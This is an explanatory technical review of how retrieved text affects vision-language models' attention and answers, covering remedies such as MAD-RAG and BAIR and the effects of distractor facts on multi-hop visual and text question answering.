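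Adding more misleading passages made the models only slightly more likely to refuse to answer. As the number of passages rose from one to ten, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 52.0% to 55.9%, while its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 18.3%. Stricter instructions increased refusals much more, but did not make Mistral better at refusing only when the evidence was misleading. With no instruction to decline, it refused 57.6% of questions with misleading evidence and correctly answered 57.7% of those with mixed evidence. Under the strictest instruction, it refused 98.2% of questions with misleading evidence but correctly answered only 9.2% of those with mixed evidence.

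Models seem more likely to decline to answer when evidence is missing than when it is wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading vision-language models on 2,079 questions, some of which the researchers had made unanswerable. The models declined when the image or text evidence was absent, but tried to reconcile degraded or contradictory evidence. An article about the wrong church poses the same difficulty because it appears to contain the date the question asks for.

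## Why can accurate facts make a model misread the image?

Retrieved text competes with the image for a model's attention, so even accurate text can weaken the image's influence on the answer. Both Zhao et al. and Jung and Wang found that adding text reduces attention to the image and makes the remaining attention less focused. Each group built a remedy that restores some of this attention and corrects some of the answers that the text had turned from right to wrong. But lost attention is at best part of the explanation, because models seem to lose just as much of it when they answer correctly. A third group argues that models attend to the image too much.

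### Attention as shares of a whole

A vision-language model handles its input as a sequence of tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word, and an image token represents a small patch of the picture. In each layer of the language model, attention determines how much information passes to each token from each of the tokens before it. The model gives each earlier token a score, converts the score into a positive weight, and divides that weight by the total of all the weights, so that the resulting shares sum to one. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own scores.

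Attention shares must sum to one, so any text that receives attention reduces the share left for everything else. Suppose the last token of the input, from which the model produces the first word of its answer, gives a weight of 40 to the image tokens and 10 to the question. The total share on the image tokens, called the visual mass, is then 40/50, or 0.8. If retrieved text adds a weight of 50, the total becomes 100 and the visual mass falls to 0.4, although the image's weight is still 40.

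A second measure, visual sharpness, describes how concentrated the attention is within the image. To calculate it, Jung and Wang first rescale the shares on the image tokens so that they sum to one. They then work out the entropy of these shares, which is low when a few tokens receive most of the attention and highest when all receive the same amount:

sharpness = 1 − entropy / (highest possible entropy)

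Suppose an image has only four tokens, which receive 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of the attention. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94, and the maximum for four tokens is ln 4 = 1.39. The sharpness is therefore 1 − 0.94/1.39 = 0.32. Sharpness ranges from 0, when all tokens receive equal attention, to 1, when a single token receives all of it.

Unlike visual mass, sharpness does not fall just because the input gets longer. If text halves the share of every image token, the rescaled shares are still 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A fall in sharpness therefore means the model has changed how it divides its attention within the image. But sharpness doesn't show whether the attention is in the right place, so a model that focuses on a cloud can score as high as one that focuses on the umbrella it was asked about.

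### What happens to attention when text is added

Zhao and colleagues compared models' attention on OK-VQA with and without oracle context. With the context, attention to image tokens in the last layer was 12.1% to 41.1% lower, depending on the model. They call this "cross-modal attention distraction".

Arithmetic alone could produce falls of this size. If adding text leaves the existing weights unchanged, the image's share of attention falls by the percentage that the text receives. In the example above, the text receives half the attention, so the image's share falls by half. A 12.1% fall could therefore mean only that the text received 12.1% of the attention, which is unsurprising because the text is supposed to help.

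The second part of their diagnosis, "intra-image attention distraction", is harder to explain that way. When retrieved text was added, the model's attention moved from the parts of the picture that mattered for the question toward the background or irrelevant objects. The evidence is a set of heat maps of individual pictures, taken from attention heads that respond strongly to images, so it doesn't show how often the shift occurs or leads to a wrong answer.

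The heat maps also depend on a correction for "sink" tokens. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that models consistently give high attention to certain image tokens, even when these are unrelated to the text. Zhao and colleagues found that the sinks stayed the same with and without retrieved text and hid the differences between the two runs, so they removed the sinks before drawing the maps.

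Zhao and colleagues also looked for the words in the retrieved text that received the most attention. These were mostly function words, digits and irrelevant terms, and their attention to the image was either spread evenly or focused on the same irrelevant regions. This may be how retrieved text changes the model's attention to the image. The text's tokens come after the image and draw information from it, so a model that attends to an uninformative word may also pick up the poorly selected image information that word carries. They describe this only as a potential correlation.

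Jung and Wang measured attention at the last input token, just before the model produces its first word. Adding text reduced both visual mass and visual sharpness in MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL. Jung and Wang acknowledge that a longer input would reduce the mass anyway, so the fall in sharpness is better evidence that text changes how these models read an image. But their measure includes every image token, so it doesn't separate the sinks from the patches that carry useful information.

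### Asking the question twice

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, MAD-RAG, starts by repeating the question after the retrieved text, so that the input runs image, question, text, question. Because a token can use only the tokens before it, the first copy of the question can attend to the image without interference from the text, while the second can use everything before it.

The second copy may still attend mostly to the text, which is closer to it. To counter this, MAD-RAG mixes in the first copy's attention to the image at every layer:

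new attention = α × (first copy's attention to the image) + (1 − α) × (second copy's attention to everything)

Suppose the first copy gives the patch with the bicycle a share of 0.30 and the second gives it 0.10. With α at its default of 0.5, the second copy uses 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. The method needs no training and increases running time by about 10%.

MAD-RAG corrected up to 74.68% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful flips. It raised that model's accuracy by 4.76 points on OK-VQA, 9.20 on Encyclopedic-VQA and 6.18 on InfoSeek, compared with the same text in an ordinary prompt. Among newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.16, 6.43 and 3.27 points on the same three benchmarks, and GLM-4.5V gained 1.01, 1.18 and 0.17.

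However, a test of the two parts of the method on OK-VQA suggests that attention mixing contributed little to LLaVA's gain:

| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question before the text | 65.46% | 63.80% |
| Question before and after the text | 69.65% | 63.85% |
| The same, with attention mixing | 70.22% | 64.91% |

Repeating the question accounts for 88% of LLaVA's gain but only 5% of Qwen's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repetition itself reduces distraction, because the second copy tends to attend to the identical words in the first. A simpler possible explanation is that, with the question on both sides of the text, the model can process the text in light of the question and then the question in light of the text. This could help it use the text regardless of any change in its attention to the image. Repeating the question in the no-knowledge run would be a useful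 control. If accuracy rose there as well, reduced distraction from the text could not fully explain the gain.

Which layers used the mixing also made little difference. LLaVA scored 70.23% on OK-VQA with mixing only in its early layers, 69.87% with it only in the middle layers, 70.10% with it only in the late layers, and 70.22% with it in all layers.

Restoring attention to the image can also cause errors. Zhao and colleagues examined questions that the model answered correctly with the ordinary prompt but wrongly with MAD-RAG. In many of these cases, the model did not attend to the relevant part of the image even when it was given no text. With the ordinary prompt, it had found the answer in the text, and in the examples they show, it still answered correctly when they removed the image. MAD-RAG restored the poor visual attention and disrupted an answer that did not depend on the image.

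### Copying from the end of the text

Attention can also be uneven within the retrieved text. Jung and Wang compared the models' descriptions of chest X-rays with different parts of the text, using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two passages share in the same order. The descriptions overlapped about equally with every part of the text when the models hadn't received it, but much more with the end when they had. The greater overlap is therefore unlikely to be due to the end of the text simply resembling X-ray descriptions in general.

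Jung and Wang divided the text into five parts and selected cases where the crucial evidence appeared in only one of them. Accuracy was highest when the evidence was in the last part. They conclude that many correct answers are coincidences, in which a model copies from the end and the right answer happens to be there. The result shows that position matters, but a model that reads the end more carefully would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell how many of the correct answers were luck.

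In an ordinary system, this bias could cause harmful flips even when the right fact is present. If a search returns five reports and the last describes a different patient's pneumonia, the model may copy that diagnosis even though the correct report is in the middle. Jung and Wang's X-ray task has the same arrangement, so the other reports, rather than the accurate one, may cause some of its flips.

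Other models tend to be most accurate when the relevant item comes first. In *Who is in the Spotlight*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave four models one relevant item and two distracting ones in different orders. The items were text passages, charts, or pairs of pictures and text. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and item type, accuracy was highest when the relevant item came first. In ten, it was lowest when that item was in the middle. With charts, however, GPT-4o scored highest when the relevant chart came last (81.3%), compared with 73.3% when it came first and 70.6% when it was in the middle.

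Adding more items made the order matter more. With three charts, GPT-4o's accuracy was 10.7 points higher in its best position than in its worst, and with twenty the gap was 15.2 points. For MiniCPM-v2.6, the gap grew from 4.0 to 11.9 points. Yao and colleagues also tried two simple remedies on Qwen2-VL-7B with five items, but neither removed the bias. Average accuracy rose from 49.21% to 55.35% when they reordered the items symmetrically, and to 53.62% when they instructed the model to treat all positions equally.

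### Restoring attention before the first word

Jung and Wang's remedy, BAIR, addresses both problems. It changes attention only once, just before the model produces its first word, and it works separately on every attention head in every layer:

1. **Measure the original attention.** The model processes the image and the question without the retrieved text. BAIR records the visual mass and sharpness for this particular question and uses them as targets.
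2. **Restore the sharpness.** The model then processes the full input. BAIR takes the scores of the image tokens, reduces the influence of low ones, and multiplies them all by a number that brings the sharpness back to its target. A quick search finds this number by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.
3. **Restore the mass.** BAIR adds the same amount to every image token's score, which raises their total share without changing the sharpness.
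4. **Choose how far to go.** A setting called αᵥ controls how much of this change to apply. At 0 the scores stay as they were, at 1 the targets are fully restored, and above 1 the image receives even more attention than it did without text.
5. **Reduce the bias toward the ends of the text.** If the first or last fifth of the text has higher scores than the text as a whole, BAIR lowers the scores in that half. The reduction is greatest at the very end and shrinks to nothing by the middle.

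The amount added in the third step has an exact formula, where *M* is the target mass:

amount = ln(*M* / (1 − *M*)) + ln(weight of all text / weight of image)

In the earlier example, the image has a weight of 40, the question and retrieved text together have 60, and the image's target share is 0.8. The amount to add is ln(0.8/0.2) + ln(60/40) = ln 6, or about 1.79. Adding ln 6 to a score multiplies its weight by six, so the image's weight becomes 240 out of 300, which is the target share of 0.8.

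Fully restoring the image's share also shrinks the shares of the question and the retrieved text. The question's share was 0.2 before the text was added and 0.1 afterward, but it drops to 10/300, or 0.03, when the image returns to 0.8. The text's share falls from 0.5 to 0.17. If αᵥ is 0.5 and the sharpness needs no correction, the image's weight rises to 98 and its share to 0.62, which leaves a larger share for the text. MedGemma did best on the X-rays at that setting.

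The fifth step works similarly. If the scores in the last fifth of the text are one point above the average, BAIR lowers the final token's score by 1, which divides its weight by about 2.7. It lowers the score of a token three quarters of the way through by 0.25. The penalty applies to all the text in the prompt, so if the question comes last, its words also get less attention.

### What the remedies achieved

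Jung and Wang tested BAIR and MAD-RAG on their three tasks. Degradation and correction are the harm and repair rates, except on the X-rays, where they measure credit lost and gained:

| Task and model | Degradation, text only | With MAD-RAG | With BAIR | Correction, text only | With MAD-RAG | With BAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, MedGemma-4B | 13.56% | 9.01% | 8.40% | 28.00% | 24.58% | 24.25% |
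| X-rays, CheXagent-8B | 10.36% | 10.19% | 6.04% | 15.88% | 16.16% | 12.38% |
| People, Qwen2.5-VL | 5.41% | 5.11% | 4.64% | 26.62% | 25.53% | 50.31% |
| People, DeepSeek-VL-7B | 2.64% | 2.65% | 2.48% | 31.05% | 30.84% | 30.95% |
| Satellite, SkySenseGPT-7B | 24.75% | 24.56% | 23.63% | 44.68% | 45.67% | 44.02% |
| Satellite, EarthDial | 6.47% | 6.22% | 5.92% | 60.82% | 62.69% | 59.70% |

BAIR reduced degradation on the X-rays by about 40% for both models, but by only 5% to 14% on the other tasks. It raised accuracy for all six models by 0.13 to 4.22 points. On the satellite images, though, both models still did worse with the text and BAIR than with no text.

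The correction rate fell for five of the six models, since a model that relies more on the image makes less use of helpful text. When Jung and Wang tested the parts of BAIR separately on the X-rays, restoring attention to the image reduced both degradation and corrections. Lowering the scores at the ends of the text preserved more corrections but prevented less degradation.

The largest gain in accuracy was 4.22 points, for Qwen2.5-VL on photographs of people. By the formula for changes in accuracy, 3.57 of those points came from extra repairs and 0.65 from fewer harmful flips. BAIR may therefore have improved this model's vision in general more than it protected the answers that were right without text.

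BAIR also needs an extra pass through the model, which increased running time by 10.22% on the X-rays and 5.37% on the photographs of people. The best value of αᵥ depends on the task, so tuning it for a new task may require a small set of questions with known answers.

MAD-RAG helped much less here than in Zhao and colleagues' tests. It cut MedGemma's degradation by a third but barely changed the other models' rates. Jung and Wang report that it corrected between 23% and 31% of the harmful flips on the people and satellite tasks, but it also caused new ones. For every hundred answers that SkySenseGPT originally got right, 24.75 became wrong when the text was added. MAD-RAG corrected 5.8 of these, which should have left 18.9, but the harm rate with MAD-RAG was 24.56%, so it must have made about 5.6 other answers wrong. The share of flips that a remedy corrects can therefore be misleading unless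 we also know how many it causes.

Instructing the six models to trust the image changed degradation by at most 1.1 points, raising it for three models and lowering it for the other three. On the satellite images, changing the text worked better than restoring attention to the image. When a program called LongLLMLingua shortened the paragraphs to their most informative parts, SkySenseGPT's harm rate fell to 19.43% and EarthDial's to 3.36%, and both models became more accurate than they were without text. Four of the five paragraphs in that task described the wrong type of land, so these paragraphs may have done more harm than any loss of attention to the image.

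### Does lost attention explain the flips?

Jung and Wang compared Qwen2.5-VL's harmful flips with its correct answers in the with-knowledge run and found that the distributions of visual mass and sharpness were statistically indistinguishable, so these measures can't be used to predict which answers will flip. This is also evidence against lost attention as the cause of the flips, since we would expect the model to lose more attention on questions where its answer turns wrong.

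Reduced attention to the image could still contribute. It might be harmless when the retrieved text contains the answer or the question requires only coarse visual information, but harmful when the question depends on a small detail. A closer test would use only questions that the model answers correctly without retrieved text, group them by how much visual detail they require, and compare the answers that stay correct when text is added with those that become wrong.

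Jung and Wang conclude instead from the matching profiles that text leaves the model effectively blind to the image even when it answers correctly. That seems too strong, because EarthDial answered 91.28% of the questions correctly even with four wrong paragraphs out of five. A model that picked a paragraph without using the image would be right about a fifth of the time.

It is also normal for the image to receive a low share of attention in some layers of a model. Liu and Wang found in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* that attention from text to image in LLaVA-1.5 falls from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.07 by layer 4 and stays near 0.04 after layer 18. Zhao and colleagues measured the last layer, where the image's share may already have been small before they added any text.

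The share of attention on the image can be low because the model has already collected the relevant visual information. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) traced how LLaVA models combine an image with a question. General information about the whole image passes into the question's tokens in the lower layers, and information about the objects relevant to the question follows in the middle layers. The model can then answer using the question's tokens without attending much to the image.

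In the prompt that Zhao and colleagues used on OK-VQA, the retrieved text comes after the image and the question. Tokens can't use what comes later, so the model processes the image and question exactly as it does in the run without retrieved text. The information that the question's tokens gathered from the image is still available, and the retrieved text can affect only how later tokens use it. Measuring attention to the image tokens alone misses the image information that later tokens get through the question's tokens.

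Attention also changes as a model writes. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that in longer answers, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then steadily fell, while attention to the model's own earlier words rose. The paper concludes that the image tokens become increasingly redundant after this early period. BAIR acts before the model generates its first word, when the image probably matters most. The later fall in attention occurs even without retrieved text and is not necessarily a fault.

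Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* that models often find the region a question is about and still answer incorrectly. They attribute this partly to text tokens that give too much attention to irrelevant parts of the image. This resembles what Zhao and colleagues saw in their heat maps, but it also happens with ordinary visual questions.

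The model may also interpret the image correctly and then abandon that interpretation. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* examined cases where the text contradicts the image, and found that models often form the correct, image-based answer in their intermediate layers, then switch to the text's answer in the final output. The paper calls this "late-layer textual override". If accurate text has the same effect, the problem is how the model weighs the two answers, and more attention to the image would help only indirectly.

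Zhao and colleagues' test of CAD fits this explanation. CAD combines a model's scores for each possible next word with and without the retrieved text, but doesn't change the model's attention. It normally exaggerates the text's effect, but at the setting they chose, its standard formula weights the scores with text at 80% and those without at 20%. On OK-VQA, CAD raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 63.80% to 65.45%, slightly more than MAD-RAG did. It lowered the model's accuracy on the other two datasets, where the answers without text are usually wrong and so of little help.

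### The opposite diagnosis

*Boosting Knowledge Utilization in Multimodal Large Language Models* (An, Nie and colleagues, 2025) argues that models underuse retrieved text, partly because they attend too much to the image. Its method, ALFAR, shifts attention from the image to the parts of the text relevant to the question. It also weighs the model's own knowledge against the retrieved text when choosing each word. The paper reports that ALFAR outperforms earlier methods by large margins on several datasets.

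In the same group's next paper, *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Vision Language Models via Knowledge Conflict Mitigation* (An, Nie and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA answered 39.2% of questions correctly by itself. Given text that always contained the right answer, it reached only 65.5%, although copying from the text would have given 100%. The paper attributes the gap to the model's persistent reliance on what it already knows.

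The two diagnoses may differ partly because the groups measure attention differently. Zhao and colleagues add up the attention on all the image tokens. The 2026 paper from An's group compares the average attention per image token with the average per text token. Suppose the image in the earlier example has 100 tokens and the retrieved text has 200. When the text is added, the image's total share falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which looks like too little attention to the image. But each image token receives 0.004 on average, compared with 0.0025 for each text token, which looks like too much attention to the image.

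The two papers may also be describing different layers. According to Zhao and colleagues, ALFAR's diagnosis concerns early layers, while their own measurement comes from the last one. Liu and Wang's figures show how much these layers can differ. A model could attend heavily to the image at the expense of the text in its first layers, then attend very little to the image by the end.

The two groups also care about different questions. A model has to use the text more to correct answers that were wrong without it, but may have to use the text less to keep answers that were right without it. Questions the model gets wrong without text far outnumber those it gets right on InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA, so a method that favors the text could raise average accuracy there and still increase the harm rate.

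Finally, the best balance between image and text may change within a single answer. To write "The church in the picture was built in 1859", a model has to use the image to identify the church and the text to find the date. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, designed tasks that require a model to switch between an image and a text as it writes. The model's attention to each source rose when it needed that source, and strengthening that attention at those points improved the results.

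Zhao and colleagues ran their own tests of ALFAR on four models and three datasets. Compared with the ordinary prompt, accuracy rose in five of the twelve combinations, fell in six and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 5.31 points, for LLaVA-1.5-7B on InfoSeek. Methods that favor the image can also lower accuracy. VHR strengthens the attention heads that respond to images, and SPIN suppresses those that pay little attention to them. Both were designed for questions without retrieved text, and with it they lowered accuracy for both LLaVA models on all three datasets.

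On InfoSeek, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.71% with the ordinary prompt, 48.09% with ALFAR, which moves attention toward the text, and 48.43% with MAD-RAG, which moves it toward the image. Each method also makes other changes, so the shift in attention may not have caused either gain. If it did, the two methods may have corrected answers to different questions, and a system would do better to adjust the balance between text and image for each question. MAD-RAG uses the same α for every question, and Zhao and colleagues list a more adaptive choice as future work.

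## Why do unfiltered facts confuse questions that need several steps?

A model can get a question that takes several steps wrong in three ways. The retrieval system may miss a fact the model needs, the model may follow a plausible fact about the wrong thing, or it may combine the right facts badly. *Find The Gap* (Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2024) compared retrieved facts with exactly the right ones. Poor retrieval caused most of the errors on two-hop questions, but a language model given the right facts still got about a fifth of the questions wrong. Results differ on how much harm extra facts do when the right ones are also present. Unrelated facts made no measurable difference in a text-only test, but facts that resembled the right ones lowered accuracy in other tests, including one with images.

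### Three ways to get the umbrella question wrong

These invented examples show how each cause could lead to a wrong answer to the two-hop question "What is the thing the man is holding used for?":

| Cause | Triples in the input | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A needed link is missing | (umbrella, used for, keeping off rain) | leaning on |
| The model follows a wrong link | (man, holds, umbrella); (umbrella, used for, keeping off rain); (bicycle, used for, riding) | riding |
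| The model combines the right links badly | (man, holds, umbrella); (umbrella, used for, keeping off rain) | an umbrella |

Without the triple (man, holds, umbrella), the model may mistake the folded umbrella for a walking stick, and then the fact about umbrellas won't help. If it answers "riding", it has used a true fact about an object the man isn't holding. If it answers "an umbrella", it has stopped one step too early.

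The two-hop question doesn't name the umbrella, so (bicycle, used for, riding) matches its wording as well as the umbrella triple does. The model can rule out the bicycle triple only by first working out what the man is holding. If the question were "What is an umbrella used for?", the bicycle triple would be easy to rule out.

Errors also compound over several steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it answers 81% of two-step questions correctly but only 66% of four-step ones.

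Ordinary retrieval mixes the three causes, but researchers can separate them by controlling which facts the model receives. If a model has exactly the right facts and still fails, it has probably combined them badly. Adding distractors to those facts shows how often the model follows wrong links, and removing a needed fact shows how much a missing fact hurts performance.

### The right facts compared with retrieved facts

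Barezi and Kordjamshidi used KRVQA, whose questions require following one or two triples from a photograph's scene graph and a knowledge base. They tested davinci-002, an early OpenAI language model. It couldn't process images, so they gave it a caption, 32 solved examples, and triples written as sentences. The visual triples came from human-made scene graphs. For comparison, they also trained a small neural network on KRVQA. This network goes through the facts four times before answering.

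| Model | Facts | One-hop questions | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | retrieved | 43.82% | 37.67% |
| Language model | exactly the right ones | 98.09% | 80.68% |
| Neural network | retrieved | 37.99% | 38.83% |
| Neural network | exactly the right ones | 90.46% | 88.57% |

(One of the paper's tables swaps the neural network's overall scores, giving 89.31% with retrieved facts and 44.36% with the right ones. Even with the swap corrected, 44.36% is higher than both of the network's scores with retrieved facts in the table above, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different run.)

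When given exactly the right facts, with none missing and no wrong triples, the language model got 1.91% of one-hop questions wrong and 19.32% of two-hop questions. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from having to combine two facts. The neural network did less than two points worse on two-hop questions than on one-hop questions, so even a small model can handle two-hop questions if it has trained on thousands of similar ones.

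Retrieval hurt accuracy about equally on both kinds of question. When given retrieved facts instead of the right ones, the language model lost 55% of its correct answers on one-hop questions and 53% on two-hop questions. These losses combine the effects of missing links and wrong ones, which the experiment can't separate.

The form of the question mattered more than the number of hops. The umbrella question starts from the man and asks for the far end of the chain. On questions of this form, the language model scored 74.54% with the right facts but only 14.49% with retrieved ones. On questions that run the other way, such as "What is left of the person holding the umbrella?", it scored 88.24% with the right facts and 51.78% with retrieved ones. Barezi and Kordjamshidi suggest that a triple is harder to retrieve when the question doesn't name its subject, as with the umbrella. This can't be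 the full explanation, because "What is left of the person holding the umbrella?" doesn't name the subject of either triple it needs, (bicycle, left of, man) and (man, holds, umbrella).

### How often do all the links arrive?

The researchers trained their retriever to place each question close to its supporting triples in a vector space and far from other triples. Training raised the share of questions for which it ranked a correct triple first from 17.5% to 59.10% when searching the knowledge base, and from 27.12% to 60.00% when searching the scene graph.

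If a question needs one triple from each source and the two searches succeed independently, both will rank a correct triple first about 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. The share could be as high as 59% if the searches tend to succeed on the same questions, or as low as 19% if they tend to succeed on different ones.

Passing more triples to the model makes a missing link less likely. A right triple was almost always among the retriever's top hundred. But a model that receives all hundred also gets up to 99 triples it doesn't need, and some of them may be plausible wrong links, which can also make it fail.

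The language model scored much lower with the right facts from only one source than with the right facts from both. It scored 19.8% with no facts, 36.6% with the right knowledge-base facts, 58.6% with the right scene-graph facts, and 87.9% with both. Together, the two sources added 68.1 points, more than the sum of their separate gains, 55.6 points. This makes sense if some questions need facts from both.

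The human-made scene graphs made the task much easier. When Barezi and Kordjamshidi generated scene graphs automatically, retrieval accuracy fell from 60% to about 19%. By the same calculation, both links would come first only about 11% of the time. A vision-language model depends less on the scene graph, since it may recognize from the image that the man is holding an umbrella.

Finding every needed passage is also difficult in collections of documents. In *DocHop-QA* (2025), one search program usually found some relevant evidence, but its top five results included everything needed for only 39% of questions. Even when given all the evidence, a model scored 48.5, compared with 58.6 for people.

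### Chains and comparisons

*M³-VQA* tests vision-language models on 13,125 questions and identifies the Wikipedia sentence that supports each step. Some questions are sequential, so each step depends on the one before. One shows a mountain and asks for the conservation status of an animal that is a popular dish in the nearest village west of the mountain. A model has to recognize the mountain as Pedraforca, identify the village as Gósol, find that the dish is wild boar, and look up the animal's status. Other questions are parallel and require looking up several things separately and comparing them. One asks which of four brands is the oldest, with two brands shown in the picture and two named in the question.

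This table shows two models' scores by number of hops, which the paper measures in Wikipedia pages. The retrieved evidence comes from one text search and one image search.

| Model | Evidence | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | none | 47.94% | 29.48% | 34.19% | 29.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | retrieved | 51.65% | 33.67% | 36.49% | 34.99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | right sentences | 71.78% | 64.18% | 63.86% | 45.01% |
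| GPT-4o | none | 51.60% | 23.30% | 24.25% | 27.93% |
| GPT-4o | retrieved | 54.93% | 30.31% | 33.17% | 33.80% |
| GPT-4o | right sentences | 73.86% | 61.40% | 63.06% | 48.04% |

Retrieval raised both models' scores at every number of hops, though these averages can hide harmful flips.

When given the right sentences, both models did much worse on questions with four or more hops than on questions with fewer. The drop comes from comparing four or more things, since every question with that many hops is parallel. The longest chains of reasoning in the dataset have three hops.

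The number of people, places or objects in the picture and the question makes little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy until it reaches four. In the paper's results, its accuracy when given the right sentences was 59.63% for one, 64.23% for two, 66.97% for three and 48.04% for four or more.

Hop counts predict difficulty even less well when models have no evidence. GPT-4o scored 27.93% on questions with four or more hops with the picture and 28.76% without it. These questions mention more things in words, so a model can earn credit without the picture, partly by guessing. *CrossModalQA* (2026), another test with images and text, also found that three-hop questions were harder than two-hop and four-hop ones. Its hardest type of question, which involves sets of images, takes three hops.

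To measure the cost of missing links, the creators of M³-VQA took sequential three-hop questions and varied how many of the three supporting sentences the models received:

| Model | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.9% | 33.8% | 43.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.2% | 35.3% | 45.7% | 59.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 17.6% | 29.0% | 36.9% | 44.0% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 13.4% | 29.6% | 39.5% | 53.9% |

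When one of the three sentences was missing, the models scored 7 to 15 points lower. Even with all three, they earned at most 60% of the available credit, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only half a point more than the 7-billion-parameter one.

Some of the lost credit is due to the questions and their reference answers rather than the models. When experts answered a sample of 200 questions, they agreed with the reference answer 93% of the time. One question shows a plant and asks for the highest point of the mountains where it grows. The supporting sentence mentions both the Cascades and the Rocky Mountains, but the only accepted answer is Mount Rainier, in the Cascades. A model that follows the link to the Rockies gets no credit, although the evidence supports that link too.

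### Can models ignore triples they don't need?

The text-only test in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* found almost no harm from irrelevant triples. It used 125 questions about things in Wikidata, with 50 triples in each prompt. On average, about 23 of the triples formed the path to the answer, and the experiment kept these in every prompt. The others were true facts about things close to the question's subject in the graph. The experiment replaced none, a quarter, half or all of these other facts with triples from an unrelated question.

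Replacing all of them changed the average score by only +0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.019 to +0.031), across 1,999 trials with four language models. The change was small at every number of hops: +0.030 for one, −0.021 for two, −0.007 for three and −0.001 for four. It was also small, at +0.015, on the 48 questions that the models couldn't answer without any triples, so they weren't simply answering from memory.

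However, the prompts already contained distractors before the experiment replaced any. In the umbrella example, the change is like replacing (bicycle, used for, riding) with (Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea). The university triple is much less likely to mislead the model, so we wouldn't expect accuracy to fall. The experiment shows that unrelated facts do no more harm than related ones, but related ones may still do harm.

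A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing that. On 77 questions, the models scored 0.752 with only the triples on the answer path, 0.737 with 25 triples in total and 0.730 with 50. None of the differences is statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the change between the path alone and 25 triples runs from a loss of 0.075 to a gain of 0.029. The true effect could be zero or a loss of several points. These questions averaged only 1.49 hops, so they provide little evidence about longer chains.

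The related facts also weren't chosen to be confusing. A question about where someone was born may come with a fact about that person's employer, which is about the right person but gives the wrong kind of answer. A more confusing distractor would give the birthplace of someone else who could be the person in the question.

The evidence on longer chains is especially weak. Only 12 of the 125 questions had four hops. Eleven of those had answers that could appear in the triples, but the supplied triples contained the full answer for only four. Distractors could do little harm on the other seven because the full answer was already missing.

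### Distractors that resemble the answer

Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, tested more confusing distractors, also without images. They took questions with two to four hops and rewrote the supporting passages with invented names, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They then added passages for several false chains, each leaving the true chain at a different hop. The false chains led to wrong answers of the same type as the correct one, such as a different person when the correct answer was a person.

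Adding the false chains lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 24.77% to 19.30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.86% to 47.74%, so at least 22% of Qwen's right answers and at least 6% of Gemini's became wrong. (Another table in the paper gives Gemini's score with the false chains as 44.27%, a loss of 6.59 points instead of 3.12.) Every model did worst on four-hop questions, but these also came with more false chains, so the extra hops may not be the reason.

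*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) compared the two kinds of distractor by inserting extra documents between those needed for the first and second hops of a question. Documents similar in topic to the first-hop document lowered accuracy more than unrelated ones did.

Whether a model reasons explicitly before answering can matter even more. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) tested a method for answering multi-hop questions from newly supplied facts. A version that gave only an answer scored 91.97% with no distractors, 50.60% with two and 38.37% with four. The full method, which first reasons about the facts and their relevance, fell only from 93.83% to 87.53%.

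Telling models to reason step by step may not be enough. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction*, instructing models to follow connections one hop at a time lowered their scores by 0.020 on two-hop questions, 0.043 on three-hop ones and 0.031 on four-hop ones. Splitting the question up didn't help either. Models scored 0.520 when they received only the right triples for each step, along with their previous answer, and 0.578 when they received everything at once. One likely reason is that a mistake in an early step carries through to the end.

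### Would the result hold for images?

A test with images found that extra material does considerable harm even when the right text is present. *Progressive Multimodal Search and Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Visual Question Answering* (2025) gave Qwen3-VL-8B questions from Encyclopedic-VQA together with the section that supports the answer. It then added retrieved material:

| Input | Accuracy |
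|---|---|
| Correct section only | 86.6% |
| Plus 10 retrieved pairs of images and text | 78.7% |
| Plus 10 pairs and text from a web search | 72.5% |
| Plus 20 pairs and text from a web search | 64.3% |

When the model was given the most extra material, at least 26% of its right answers became wrong. The paper suggests that pictures of similar-looking but irrelevant things make it harder for the model to identify what the question is about.

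This may explain why the text-only result doesn't carry over. When a question names its subject, the model can use the name to reject facts about other things, but if a picture replaces the name, the model first has to recognize the subject. For example, it would have to tell the SS Monterey from the RMS Mauretania to give the right launch date. However, the extra images and text also made the input much longer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of similarity.

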